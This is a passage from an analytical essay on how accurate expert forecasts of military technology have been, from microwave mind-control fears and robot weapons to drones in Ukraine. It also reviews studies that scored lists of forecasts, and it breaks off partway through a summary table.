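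In the 1960s American officials discovered that someone was directing low-level microwaves at their embassy in Moscow, and some feared an attempt at mind control. In 1965, at the White House's request, the Pentagon started Project Pandora, a secret study of how microwaves affect behaviour. Over about four years, researchers exposed monkeys to microwaves, as well as sailors who had not been told. The results were mixed and the scientists quarrelled over them. The project ended in 1970, and officials eventually attributed the signal to eavesdropping.

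Weinberger suspects that specialists could have told the Pentagon at the time that the Soviets were unlikely to have such a weapon. She still thinks some research was reasonable, because so little was known about how microwaves affect the body. As with General Keegan's particle beam, American officials had inferred an enemy breakthrough from something they could not explain. They had no published experiment to repeat, so they had to look for the effect themselves.

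### Which false alarms could still come true

The difference between the cobalt bomb and the hafnium bomb is whether anyone other than the people making the claim has shown the effect that the weapon needs.

| Weapon | Effect confirmed independently? | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive dust | Yes | Better weapons and little support inside governments |
| Cobalt bomb | Yes, for the radioactivity it relies on | Little military use |
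| Antimatter bomb | Yes | No way to make or store enough |
| Hafnium bomb | No | No reliable trigger, and no chain reaction |
| Microwave mind control | No | No sign that it was possible |

The test would have worked at the time. In 1950 Lilienthal and Bacher objected to the alarm about hydrogen bombs without disputing the physics, while by 2003 critics of the hafnium programme were objecting almost entirely to the physics. But a "yes" only means that the weapon deserves further thought. Antimatter passes the test, for example, but an antimatter bomb is still far out of reach.

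The reason a weapon was never built also affects how long a false alarm about it is likely to stay false. A government with hydrogen bombs could probably build a cobalt bomb if it decided to, so forecasters have to keep watching what governments want, as they do with Poseidon. A government couldn't build a hafnium bomb just by deciding to, because someone would first have to find a trigger that other laboratories could reproduce, and then a way for one nucleus to set off the next.

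## Robot weapons and drones

Unlike the hafnium bomb, robot weapons do not depend on a doubtful physical effect. By the 1960s engineers could already build the vehicles, guns and radios they needed, but not a machine that recognised what was in front of it. Most forecasts of robot weapons were essentially guesses about how soon somebody would build such a machine.

### The Walking Bomb, 1968

*Unless Peace Comes*, the 1968 book that contained MacDonald's chapter on weather weapons, also had a chapter on self-controlling weapons by the British engineer Meredith Thring. According to Thangam, Thring claimed that researchers would solve object recognition within ten years, or by about 1978. One of his ideas was the Walking Bomb, an armoured robot with a nuclear device inside. It would march towards a city, fire at enemies on the way and explode when it arrived. People in the city would watch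 in horror as it approached, but the attacker could call it off if diplomats reached an agreement.

Thangam thinks such a weapon obviously would not have been effective. By 1968 a missile could carry a nuclear bomb to another continent in about half an hour, whereas a walking robot would have given the defenders days to mine a road or destroy a bridge. There is no sign that anyone built one. The closest thing is Russia's Poseidon drone, which would also be far slower than a missile. Such a machine is better suited to the sea than to land because it has to recognise very little in open water.

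Thring's date for object recognition was almost forty years too early. In the 1970s, programs could pick out simple shapes in tidy scenes. They became reliable with ordinary photographs only in the 2010s, and in 2015 the best ones made slightly fewer errors than a trained person on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object. Thangam writes that image detection "remains limited" but cites no test results. The remark is out of date for everyday photographs but more defensible for a battlefield, where objects may be camouflaged, half hidden or fake, and where a mistake can kill someone.

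Harvey Wheeler, an American political scientist, wrote the book's chapter on computers. He also co-wrote *Fail-Safe*, a novel in which a technical fault sends American bombers to attack Moscow. Wheeler expected armed forces to use computers to control weapons, make policy and run military programmes. He distinguished direct digital control, in which the computer does everything, from supervisory control, in which a person can intervene. Thangam calls these predictions "eerily accurate", and computers did spread into all three areas. But the distinction deserves little credit as a forecast, because it is easier to list two kinds of control than to predict which one armies will choose and when.

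One contributor, the French general André Beaufre, thought the rifle, machine-gun, mortar and artillery had "attained their definitive forms", and that better materials and manufacturing would improve them but not fundamentally change them. This has held up well, since soldiers in Ukraine still use all four. However, small drones that drop grenades now do part of the mortar's job, and nobody could have predicted that from his forecast.

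### Westmoreland's automated battlefield, 1969

In October 1969 General William Westmoreland, head of the US Army and former commander of American forces in Vietnam, told an association of the army's supporters that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield" (*Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*). He expected round-the-clock surveillance of the whole battlefield, computers that would help evaluate the intelligence, and automated fire control that would direct weapons at the enemy almost instantly.

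Westmoreland based this forecast on what had gone wrong in Vietnam, where his army had plenty of helicopters and firepower but often could not find the enemy. Armies had traditionally needed many soldiers to hold an enemy in place. He reasoned that they would need far fewer if sensors could follow the enemy continuously and the first shot nearly always hit. He still expected to need highly mobile troops, and he admitted that some people would find the forecast unrealistic because the infantry was still doing most of the fighting in Vietnam.

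Part of the system already existed. In the summer of 1966 the JASON scientists had proposed a barrier of mines and electronic sensors across the Ho Chi Minh trail in Laos. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White* (2004), they thought the barrier might be ready about a year after approval, using parts that were available or nearly so. The parts needed more work than JASON expected, but the first operational flight took place in November 1967, about fourteen months after the Pentagon set up a task force. JASON's estimate was one of the more accurate in this history, probably because it looked only about a year ahead.

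Westmoreland was sceptical at first. He called the plan "a noble idea" but highly theoretical, because no fence would work without soldiers to guard it. He may have changed his mind in early 1968, when the sensors proved very effective at tracking the troops besieging American marines at Khe Sanh.

Aircraft dropped the sensors in strings of five or six, so that at least three in each string would survive the fall. The network had about 20,000 of them, mostly microphones and vibration detectors. Other aircraft circled overhead and relayed the signals to a centre in Thailand, where two of the most powerful computers then available matched each signal to a map of the trail. Analysts could work out a convoy's speed and direction from the signals and predict where it would be next, and bombers sometimes arrived within five minutes.

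The sensors could detect noises and tremors but could not identify what had caused them. Wind, thunder and frogs set them off. The North Vietnamese drove animals along the trail to create false reports, and hung buckets of urine to fool detectors that were supposed to smell people. Even a correct signal did not show exactly where a truck was, so aircraft bombed the whole zone around it.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the US Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged 6,000 trucks in the dry season of 1968–69, 10,000 in the next and 20,000 in the one after. Senate staff pointed out in 1971 that the latest total exceeded the American embassy's estimate of all the trucks in North Vietnam. Intelligence agencies cut the pilots' claims by 75%. The historian Eduard Mark later found that the claims roughly matched the number of trucks North Vietnam had imported, so they are possible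 but unconfirmed. None of these figures measures how many trucks the sensors had found. In 1972 North Vietnamese tanks reached South Vietnam by the Ho Chi Minh Trail without being detected.

The sensor network passed the first three steps of arrival and had some effect, but it fell far short of the battlefield Westmoreland had promised for 1979. The US Army tried again in the early 2000s with the Future Combat System, which was supposed to link lighter vehicles, robots, sensors and guided weapons. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article on why American officials expect too much from new weapons, reports that the army cancelled it after spending at least $19 billion. A later study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that managers in the programme believed they had to stay positive to keep people motivated, instead of dwelling on problems.

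### Strategic Computing, 1983

In October 1983 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme to give weapons something like human judgement. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) illustrates the need with an incident from a recent war. A computer-controlled radar was tracking four aircraft that approached in a group and then suddenly flew off in four directions. The radar kept aiming at the middle of the group until it had lost all of them. Any person could have seen what was wrong, but programmers at home took several days to correct the error.

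DARPA expected the new technology to emerge over the coming decade, by about 1993, and estimated that the first five years would cost $600 million. Armed forces might then launch "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on long reconnaissance and attack missions. The programme's three test projects were an autonomous vehicle, a computerised assistant for pilots, and a system to help a naval commander manage a battle. The programme also set measurable targets. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* lists one for speech recognition, a vocabulary of 10,000 words in an office or 500 in a noisy place.

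The land vehicle was the hardest test of recognition. Time magazine reported that the $900,000 prototype confused shadows with logs, wobbled as it approached gates and got mixed up at intersections. The Pentagon hoped to have a model by the 1990s that could perform complex manoeuvres and travel at 25 miles per hour. The vision system alone would need a computer handling nearly 10 billion instructions a second, about ten times as many as the supercomputers of the day could.

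DARPA gave up on the vehicle in the late 1980s, and no armed force had anything like it by 1993. The agency returned to the problem in 2004 with a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. The best entrant covered about seven miles of a course more than 140 miles long. Five vehicles finished a similar course the following year, though they did not face enemy fire.

The difficulty came from the software as well as the slow computers. DARPA was most impressed by expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules, but these work only when the specialist can state the rules. A driver can explain how to find a street on a map but not how to tell a shadow from a log, so nobody could write the rules the vehicle needed. The programs that eventually succeeded learned their own rules from huge numbers of labelled photographs.

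### Ogarkov's precise weapons, 1984

Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, was more interested in weapons that find their targets accurately than in machines that think. *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War* (FitzGerald, 1986) traces his argument, which began with nuclear weapons, through his books, articles and interviews. In May 1984 Ogarkov told the Soviet army newspaper *Red Star* that nuclear powers faced a paradox. They were more and more able to destroy each other but less and less able to disarm each other, because enough of the victim's missiles would always survive for a devastating reply. He also thought even limited use of nuclear weapons would lead both sides to fire everything they had.

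A general who accepted this needed other weapons that he could use. Ogarkov is best known in the West for claiming that precise conventional weapons were approaching nuclear weapons in their effects. He said this change was already under way and gave no date for its completion, though FitzGerald quotes his estimate that the main weapon systems changed every 10 to 12 years.

The first big test came seven years later, in the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* credits guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors with helping to win the ground war in 100 hours, with very few coalition casualties. Iraq had modelled its forces on the Soviet ones, so this was fairly close to the kind of battle Ogarkov had in mind. But Iraq was much weaker than the coalition, and fewer than one in ten of the bombs the coalition dropped were guided. In 2003 similar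 weapons quickly defeated Iraq's regular army again, but did much less against the insurgency that followed.

Ogarkov was therefore about right if he meant that a few accurate bombs could destroy a bridge or headquarters that planners might once have assigned to a nuclear weapon. Precise weapons have not replaced nuclear weapons in their main purpose, which is to threaten the destruction of a whole country. Some Russian experts went further. According to a Department of Defense study written after the 1991 war, they predicted that precision weapons and "weapons based on new physical principles" would displace nuclear weapons in 8 to 10 years. More than thirty years later, Russia relies more heavily on nuclear weapons and has new systems and a new doctrine for them.

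### Where the missing parts came from

Most of these forecasters were right about what a future weapon would do and wrong about what it would look like:

| Function | Form expected | Form that came | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target without a crew and explode | Armoured walking robot | Small flying drone, usually with a remote pilot | No date given |
| Find and hit an enemy within minutes | Central army network of ground sensors, computers and guns | Satellites, aircraft and guided bombs, then cheap drones with cameras | At least 12 years |
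| Choose a route and attack without a driver | Large vehicle that reasons from rules | Small drones with software trained on examples, still partly experimental | About 30 years |

Forecasters were wrong about the forms robot weapons would take largely because they expected governments to develop the missing technology. DARPA wrote that spin-offs from its programme would "surge into our industrial community". Much of the technology instead passed from civilian industry to the military. Phone makers drove down the price of small cameras, motion sensors and batteries, and hobbyists bought small drones long before armies ordered them in large numbers. The graphics chips that made modern image recognition possible were designed for video games.

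In 2012, researchers at the University of Toronto trained the image-recognition program that started the rapid progress of the 2010s. They used 1.2 million photographs and two graphics cards that could together do about 3 trillion calculations a second, roughly 300 times the speed that the designers of DARPA's vehicle thought its vision would need. The comparison is loose, because training a program takes far more computing than running it, but it suggests that the project would have struggled even with the computer its designers wanted.

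Military money also paid for much of the early research on computers and AI, and GPS began as an American military project. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* recounts that government auditors criticised the project in 1977 because its future users had not shown that they needed it. In 1991 soldiers carried receivers that weighed eight kilograms. The receiver in a phone now weighs almost nothing, mainly because of a civilian market for hundreds of millions of them.

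The same article explains such histories with Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. The first half fits Thring, Westmoreland and DARPA very well. The second half fits less well, because none of them underestimated the long-run effect. They did not foresee how cheap such weapons would become. Westmoreland and the American forecasters who predicted unmanned systems in the 1990s imagined systems that only a rich army could afford.

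### Drones in Ukraine

*Toys Against the People (Or Remote Warfare)*, published in the American magazine Science for the People in the early 1970s, described something much more like today's drones than Thring's robot was. It discussed vehicles that carry a television camera and send the picture to a distant pilot, who has the illusion of being on board. It noted that radio control worked only within line of sight "unless cables are used", or unless other aircraft relayed the signal. Engineers were already working on the concept, so this was hardly a long-range forecast. It held up because a human pilot did the recognising, and nobody had to automate that first.

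The pilot of most small attack drones in Ukraine watches the picture from the drone's camera and steers it into a target. Asia Times' *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), an opinion article, explains that jamming of the radio link has forced operators to use drones that unwind a spool of fibre-optic cable behind them. Operators also have to stay fairly near the front, where the enemy can attack them, and the supply of skilled operators limits how many drones can fly at once.

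Drones have become one of the deadliest weapons of the war. Their exact share of the losses is uncertain, because neither army publishes full casualty records and several weapons may hit the same vehicle before it is lost. Drones have easily passed the third step of arrival. Their effect is close to what Westmoreland described, since troops who move in the open near the front can expect to be seen and attacked within minutes. This came more than forty years after his deadline, and it has not produced the quick victories he hoped for, perhaps because both sides have drones.

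How far the drones choose their own targets depends partly on how autonomy is defined. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some weapons met that standard decades ago, such as the Israeli Harpy, a drone that searches for enemy radars and dives into them. It detects the radars' transmissions, so it does not have to recognise anything by sight. Bächle and Bareis (2025) use a stricter standard in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* and conclude that weapons completely beyond human control are largely "a conceptual possibility rather than an actual military reality".

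Some drones do not fit neatly into either of Wheeler's two categories. Their software keeps them on course for a target after the pilot has chosen it, even if jamming cuts the link. A person makes the decision but cannot change it in the last seconds. Asia Times reported in November 2025 that Ukraine had also experimented with autonomous swarms, though not of the insect-sized drones that some forecasters now warn about. Because jamming can cut a drone's link to its pilot, both armies have a strong reason to develop drones that do not need one.

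The article predicts that drones will first supplement and then replace fighter jets, submarines and every other crewed weapon, mainly because they cost so much less. It calls its predictions "fairly obvious and easy", but gives no date for this one. Lower cost is a good reason to expect many more drones but a weaker reason to expect them to replace everything else, since a cheap drone has a short range and carries little, and a drone that could do a submarine's job would not be cheap. Navies did eventually give up the battleships that Percy Scott had called useless in 1914, but that took another three decades or more, and happened more because of aircraft than submarines.

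## Studies that scored whole lists of forecasts

A fair count of how often experts are right should start from a whole list of forecasts written down before anyone knew the outcomes. Otherwise it will tend to include the memorable forecasts and miss the ordinary ones. People still write about Meredith Thring's walking bomb because it is such a strange idea, but hardly anyone remembers a correct forecast from the late 1990s that armies would use computers widely on the battlefield.

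Someone still has to decide which sentences in a book are forecasts, what would make each one true, and when to check. These decisions greatly affect the scores, and published scores for long-range technology forecasts run from 14% to 76%.

### Calder's book, chapter by chapter

Nigel Calder's *Unless Peace Comes* (1968) is a natural place to start, because its chapters covered most kinds of weapon. Thangam discusses six of them:

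| Author | What the chapter expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beaufre | Rifles, machine-guns, mortars and artillery would not change fundamentally | Right |
| Wheeler | Computers would control weapons, help to make policy and run military programmes | Right |
| Thring | Machines would recognise objects within ten years, making robot weapons possible | Almost forty years late, and nobody built the walking bomb |
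| Fetizon and Magat | Drugs could disable a whole country | No |
| MacDonald | Countries might turn hurricanes, earthquakes and ice sheets into weapons | No |
| Noel-Baker | Science would never level off, so an arms race would make any future war deadlier | New weapons kept coming, but no later war has killed as many people as the Second World War |

Philip Noel-Baker campaigned for disarmament and did not forecast a particular weapon. Of the other five authors, two were right and three were wrong, which suggests a hit rate of 40%. But the book had eleven chapters on kinds of weapon or warfare, and the six left out of this count covered guerrilla war, the spread of nuclear weapons, new nuclear explosives, aircraft and missiles, undersea warfare and germ weapons. The hit rate would be 73% if all six were right and 18% if all six were wrong.

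Thangam picked chapters to represent the full range of the book, but did so in 2026, knowing how things had turned out. Thangam also thinks the book is valuable partly because so many of its predictions were wrong. Selection bias can therefore return even when the list is more than fifty years old. A chapter is also a poor unit to count, because MacDonald's contained at least six separate schemes, while Beaufre's best-known forecast was that very little would change.

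### Eighty-one forecasts for 2020

The most careful study of military forecasts is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, two leaders of the US Army Research Laboratory. They searched for works from the 1990s that described the military technology of 2020, and rejected any that gave a vague date or too little technical detail. That left five sources: a magazine article, a report from a defence think tank, a book by the analyst Michael O'Hanlon, a US Army study, and a war novel by an army intelligence officer. They extracted 81 forecasts from these, for example that robotic vehicles would serve as scouts and that front-line troops would have palm-sized drones.

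Kott and Perconti judged whether a technology had arrived using technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale of how finished a technology is. At level 1 scientists have observed only the basic principles, at level 8 a complete system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has worked in real missions. They required level 8. They reasoned that a system can reach level 9 only if a suitable war or mission comes along, which depends more on politics than on engineering. A forecast also passed if the system was on sale or if an armed force was using it, even experimentally. The technology could meet these criteria in any technologically advanced country.

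Ten assessors, all senior civilian scientists working for the US Army, scored the forecasts separately. Each could skip forecasts outside their own field, but every forecast received at least four scores. Scores ran from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). When the assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view rather than an average, giving extra weight to the people who knew the field best and to clear published evidence.

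The mean accuracy was 0.76, and 66 of the 81 forecasts (81%) were at least half right. Kott and Perconti also report that 89% of the forecasts pointed to a promising direction of research. This is a very weak test, because forecasts of laser weapons would have passed it throughout the decades when nobody could field one.

Accuracy varied a lot by type of technology:

| Type of technology | Mean accuracy |
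|---|---|
| Weapons fired at targets in direct view | 0.50 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 0.66 |
| Protection | 0.67 |
| Weapons fired at targets out of view | 0.75 |
| Command and control | 0.81 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 0.94 |
| Sensors | 0.95 |

Kott and Perconti grouped the last three as information technologies. Forecasts about these averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for forecasts about physical technologies. Of the 38 information forecasts, 36 were at least half right, compared with 30 of the 43 physical ones. If the two kinds were equally easy to forecast, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 200 tries.

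The lowest score, 0.50, belongs to the group closest to what people usually mean by new weapons, including lasers and electromagnetic guns. But it covers only nine forecasts, and some contradict each other. O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons or electromagnetic guns on ground vehicles or aircraft by 2020, while the novel had aircraft carrying both. At most one forecast in each contradictory pair could be right, so those four forecasts were bound to pull the average towards a half. The groups also don't fully separate information technologies from physical ones, because the cyber and electronic group includes weapons that use microwaves or electromagnetic pulses to damage equipment.

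### What the 76% leaves out

Kott and Perconti excluded nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, anything purely naval or purely for air forces, and anything too secret to check in published sources. Their study would therefore not have covered the atomic bomb, nerve agents or the cobalt bomb. Their figure applies to army equipment, and it would be a mistake to extend it to weapons of mass destruction.

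They also removed the forecasters' caveats. If a forecaster wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they recorded a forecast that it would be available by then. This makes the forecasts easier to score but impossible to check for calibration. O'Hanlon, who supplied more of the forecasts than anyone else, had discussed his uncertainties at length.

Many of the forecasts were about technology that already existed. One, from 1996, was that aircraft would drop sensors that detected an enemy's heat, movement, sound and fumes. American sensors on the Ho Chi Minh trail had already done much of this. Another was that tanks would fire laser-guided shells, which artillery already had. Forecasts like these deserve some credit, because armies do abandon technologies, but they are much safer than forecasting a weapon that works on an untried principle.

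Level 8 roughly corresponds to the second step of arrival, in which somebody has built the weapon. A forecast could score 1 even if no army ever bought the system in quantity or gained anything from it. By the same test, the 1930s forecasts of gas raids on cities would have scored well, because the gas, the bombs and the aircraft all existed.

The assessors worked for the organisation that had paid to develop many of these technologies, and the study appeared two years before the forecasts' deadline. Neither fact is likely to have changed the result much, because most of the scores were either 0 or 1. Kott and Perconti consider it a far more serious gap that they did not count technologies that arrived without being forecast.

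### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". After the century ended, Albright (2002) had a panel judge the forecasts for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that the panel had eight judges, who used five grades ranging from a remarkable success to "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate.

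About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields, including defence. This is close to the pattern Kott and Perconti found, although the two studies used different forecasters, judges and decades. Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more powerful in 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend. Few weapons have such a trend, and the hafnium bomb and the steered hurricane had none.

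The judges gave some of their best marks to pervasive business use of computers and to satellites that broadcast directly to homes. They gave some of their worst to human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for mining, and cheap, reasonably effective defence against ballistic missiles. One of the top four forecasts was that lasers would have many applications, and Kahn and Wiener's examples included measuring, welding and destruction. No armed force had a high-power laser weapon in 2002, so the forecast presumably earned its high mark for the peaceful uses.

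Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser considers a charitable reading, in which they thought only that most of the innovations had a good chance. But they also said they would accept even bets, give or take a factor of five, on a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. That implies a chance of 17% to 83% for each, so they must have given those on the main list a chance above 83%. If so, they expected at least 83 of the 100 to happen, and about 45 did, which is very poor calibration.

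*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) contains an older list of forecasts, from a survey of experts by the research institute RAND that included a panel on weapons. One person's enthusiasm counts for less in a panel than in a book like Calder's. But the survey is not among the scored forecasts that Kott and Perconti review, so it doesn't yet help estimate how often experts are right.

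### How 14% and 76% can both be true

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that 38 to 39% of forecasts succeeded at horizons of up to ten years, and only 14% at longer ones. These results seem to contradict Kott and Perconti's, but Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted year. If someone in 2000 forecast a technology for 2020, it had to arrive between 2014 and 2026. If it arrived in 2005, the forecast would count as a failure, whereas Kott and Perconti would count it as a success.

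An invented example shows how far apart the two tests can be. Suppose that experts in 2000 forecast 100 technologies for 2020:

| When it arrived | Number | Right on existence by 2020? | Right on the date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2013 | 66 | Yes | No |
| 2014 to 2020 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| 2021 to 2026 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Later or never | 20 | No | No |
| **Score** | | **76%** | **14%** |

The example exaggerates how often technologies arrive early. In the real data, Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early. If that was also true of the long-range forecasts, about half of the events had happened by the predicted year, or fewer if Fye and colleagues left out events that never happened. Changing the test could therefore raise the score from 14% to perhaps 50%, but not to 76%. The rest of the gap probably remains because Kott and Perconti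 scored many forecasts of modest improvements to existing equipment and gave partial credit.

The two studies also cover somewhat different time horizons. Fye and colleagues removed forecasts for more than 20 years ahead because there were so few, while most of those Kott and Perconti scored were for 20 years ahead or more.

Which score is more useful depends on the decision. A government choosing what to research mainly needs to know whether a weapon will be possible at all, while one deciding when to replace its air defences needs the date. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and methods based on numerical trends were best at predicting when. This fits several of the older cases. Thring and Wells were each right that a machine would eventually exist, but one put the date decades too early and the other decades too late.

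The Tauri Group, an American analysis company, did a larger study for the Pentagon in 2012. New Space Economy reports that its analysts took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and could check 1,055 against later evidence. Six of the eight forecasting methods they compared did better than random guessing, and forecasts with shorter horizons again did better. But the analysts could not build a model that predicted which forecasts would be accurate. One of the team, Carie Mullins, also worked on the study by Fye and colleagues, so the similar findings are not fully independent.

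The analysts had to discard forecasts too vague to check, as all these studies do to some extent. Discarding them could lower the score, because vague forecasts are easier to defend afterwards, or raise it, because forecasters who commit to a date and a measurable result may know the subject better.

### Counting the misses

The US Army commissioned a large forecast, called STAR21, from the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. It appeared in 1992 and looked about 15 years ahead in most fields, with some broader trends over 30 years. When the 15 years were up, Lyons, Chait and Willcox (2008), in *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21 Report*, asked senior army scientists to grade it. Unlike the other studies, theirs includes developments that the forecasters had missed:

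| Verdict | Topics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| About right | 28 | Sensors for germs, composite materials |
| Progress was faster than forecast | 6 | Computer memory |
| Progress was slower than forecast | 27 | Electromagnetic guns, automatic target recognition |
| Wrong | 23 | Free-electron lasers to destroy missiles, weather modification |
| Missed | 22 | Small drones, robots for dealing with roadside bombs |

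The scientists gave STAR21 a C overall. Lyons and colleagues write that about a quarter of the predictions were about right, but they count the misses in the total. Without the misses, 28 of the 84 forecasts, or a third, were about right. Adding the six where progress was faster than expected gives 40%. Both figures are well below 76%, although STAR21 had a shorter horizon and its graders were also army scientists. Its topics were more speculative, including spider silk and armour made from biological composites, and the graders asked whether progress had matched the forecast, which is a stricter test than whether a working system exists somewhere.

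If the first two rows and the last row of the table together cover the developments that arrived roughly on time or sooner, the forecasters had predicted about 60% of them (34 of 56). The true share is probably lower, because the graders listed only those missed developments that occurred to them.

STAR21's most serious misses were in computing and communications. It did not predict the World Wide Web, the spread of wireless devices or the huge number of personal computers that people would connect to the internet. This complicates the finding that information technology is easy to forecast. In a field where almost everything improves, most of what a forecaster lists will arrive, so the hit rate can be high even when the list leaves out many developments, including the biggest ones.

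A little more time might have helped, since a similar US Air Force study in 1995 did anticipate wireless networks, handheld satellite navigation and the importance of the internet, but by then the public was already using the first web browsers. In a later paper, *Forecasting Science and Technology for the Department of Defense* (2009), Lyons, Chait and Valdes conclude that gradual changes are easier to predict than revolutions. They suggest that forecasters look for separate fields that are coming together, as radio, electronics and display screens did in radar.

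The date of grading can matter as much as the date of the forecast. In 2008, the scientists listed neural networks, programs that learn from examples, among the things STAR21 got wrong, because the army was hardly using them. In 2012, a neural network started the rapid progress in image recognition that Thring had expected by 1978. The verdict was fair for a 15-year forecast, but anyone who took it to mean neural networks had failed was badly misled.

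The graders said they did not need studies like STAR21 to follow their own fields, but they valued them for helping to justify research budgets to the army's leaders. That use gives forecasters a reason to be optimistic, which may help explain why 27 topics moved more slowly than forecast and only six moved faster.

### A forecaster who graded himself

O'Hanlon wrote his book in 2000 to argue against the popular idea that new technology was about to transform war. He divided military technology into 29 areas and predicted how much each would change by 2020. Moderate change meant an improvement of a few per cent to a few tens of per cent, high change meant roughly 50 to 100%, and revolutionary change meant that armed forces could do important things they could not even attempt before. In 2018 he went back over the list. O'Hanlon, in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military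 Affairs, 2000-2020*, kept 19 of his 29 ratings and changed ten:

| Rating in 2000 | Areas | Unchanged in 2018 | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High | 8 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

He concludes that his cautious view was generally right, and broadly it was. He correctly picked computer hardware and software as the two areas heading for a revolution. But by his own later judgement, all eight of his forecasts of high change were wrong. Seven areas, including chemical sensors, biological weapons and radio-frequency weapons, changed less than he expected, and the eighth, robotics, changed more.

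By 2018 O'Hanlon rated 24 of the 29 areas as moderate. A forecast of "moderate" for every area would have required no knowledge of them and scored 83%, compared with his 66%. It would still have been useless, because it would have missed computers and robotics, the areas where a military most needed the warning. A simple percentage gives an error about jet fuel the same weight as an error about drones.

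O'Hanlon attributes his mistake about robotics to studying each technology separately, which led him to underestimate what small computers, sensors and aircraft could do in combination. He also expected much better computers but did not foresee how vulnerable they would make the forces that relied on them. He thinks this vulnerability may be the most important development of the period. Neither error would lower the score of a list that covered only whether robots and better computers would exist.

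Kott and Perconti took many of their forecasts from the same book, so their results are not independent of his. Even so, the two studies' findings on radio-frequency weapons seem to conflict. O'Hanlon concluded that these weapons had progressed less than he expected, but Kott and Perconti placed most of them in a group of forecasts that scored 0.94. Both findings can be right, because a weapon can pass its tests and still disappoint.

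### Who would get the bomb

None of these lists covers nuclear weapons in any detail. The closest thing to a scored list is a study of forecasts about which countries would acquire them. Like the forecasts of the first Soviet bomb, these were about the spread of an existing weapon. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, uses predictions that specialists and other well-educated forecasters made in 1988 and 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test within 5, 10 and 25 years.

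Over 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 questions, a base rate of 12%. The researchers had chosen countries that could plausibly want a bomb. If they had included countries such as Iceland and Fiji, the base rate would have been much lower and all the forecasters would have looked more accurate.

When the specialists thought a country more likely than not to get the bomb, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. The specialists also gave a chance above 50% in 51 of the 69 cases where a country did get the bomb, while the others did so in 46 of 111. Since fewer of their positive predictions were wrong, they did not catch more cases simply by predicting the bomb more often. Both groups overestimated the risk on average, but the specialists did so by less.

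This is some of the best evidence that expertise helps with long-range forecasts about weapons, but it is limited. Only 4 specialists took part in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. All the successes concern India, Pakistan and North Korea, so a specialist who had followed those three countries closely would have done very well. Specialists in the same study had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders.

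The forecasters also had trouble with long periods. If a country has a constant 10% chance of getting the bomb in any five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Forecasters who gave some chance for the first five years usually gave a higher one for longer periods, but the increase was too small to fit a constant risk. They may have believed that the risk would fall, but Tetlock and colleagues think it more likely that they stayed too close to their first estimate.

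In 1997 the researchers also asked about the chance of someone using a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the specialists put it at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse with the same knowledge and reasoning. Twenty-five years is too short a period to show which group was better calibrated on such a rare event.

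## How often the forecasts came true, and what told them apart

Published accuracy rates range from 14% to 76%, but they come from lists that include ordinary technologies as well as weapons, and the study with the highest rate left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A rate for weapons like the atomic bomb and the death ray therefore has to come from individual cases. Of eighteen such weapons, armed forces fielded nine, and only three had the effect experts had forecast.

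### Eighteen weapons and four steps

The count is rough because the eighteen cases are not a random sample. Historians and journalists have mostly written about them because a forecast was strikingly right or absurdly wrong. Each kind of weapon gets one row, however many experts forecast it. The table leaves out the submarine because it is remembered mainly for the admirals' mistake. It also leaves out forecasts about who would get or use an existing weapon, such as those about the first Soviet bomb and terrorist attacks.

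A weapon can pass a step late. A question mark means that the score could reasonably go the other way.

| Weapon and forecaster | Possible | Built | Fielded | Effect as forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers that end a war in weeks (Douhet, 1921) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Atomic bomb (Frisch and Peierls, 1940) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
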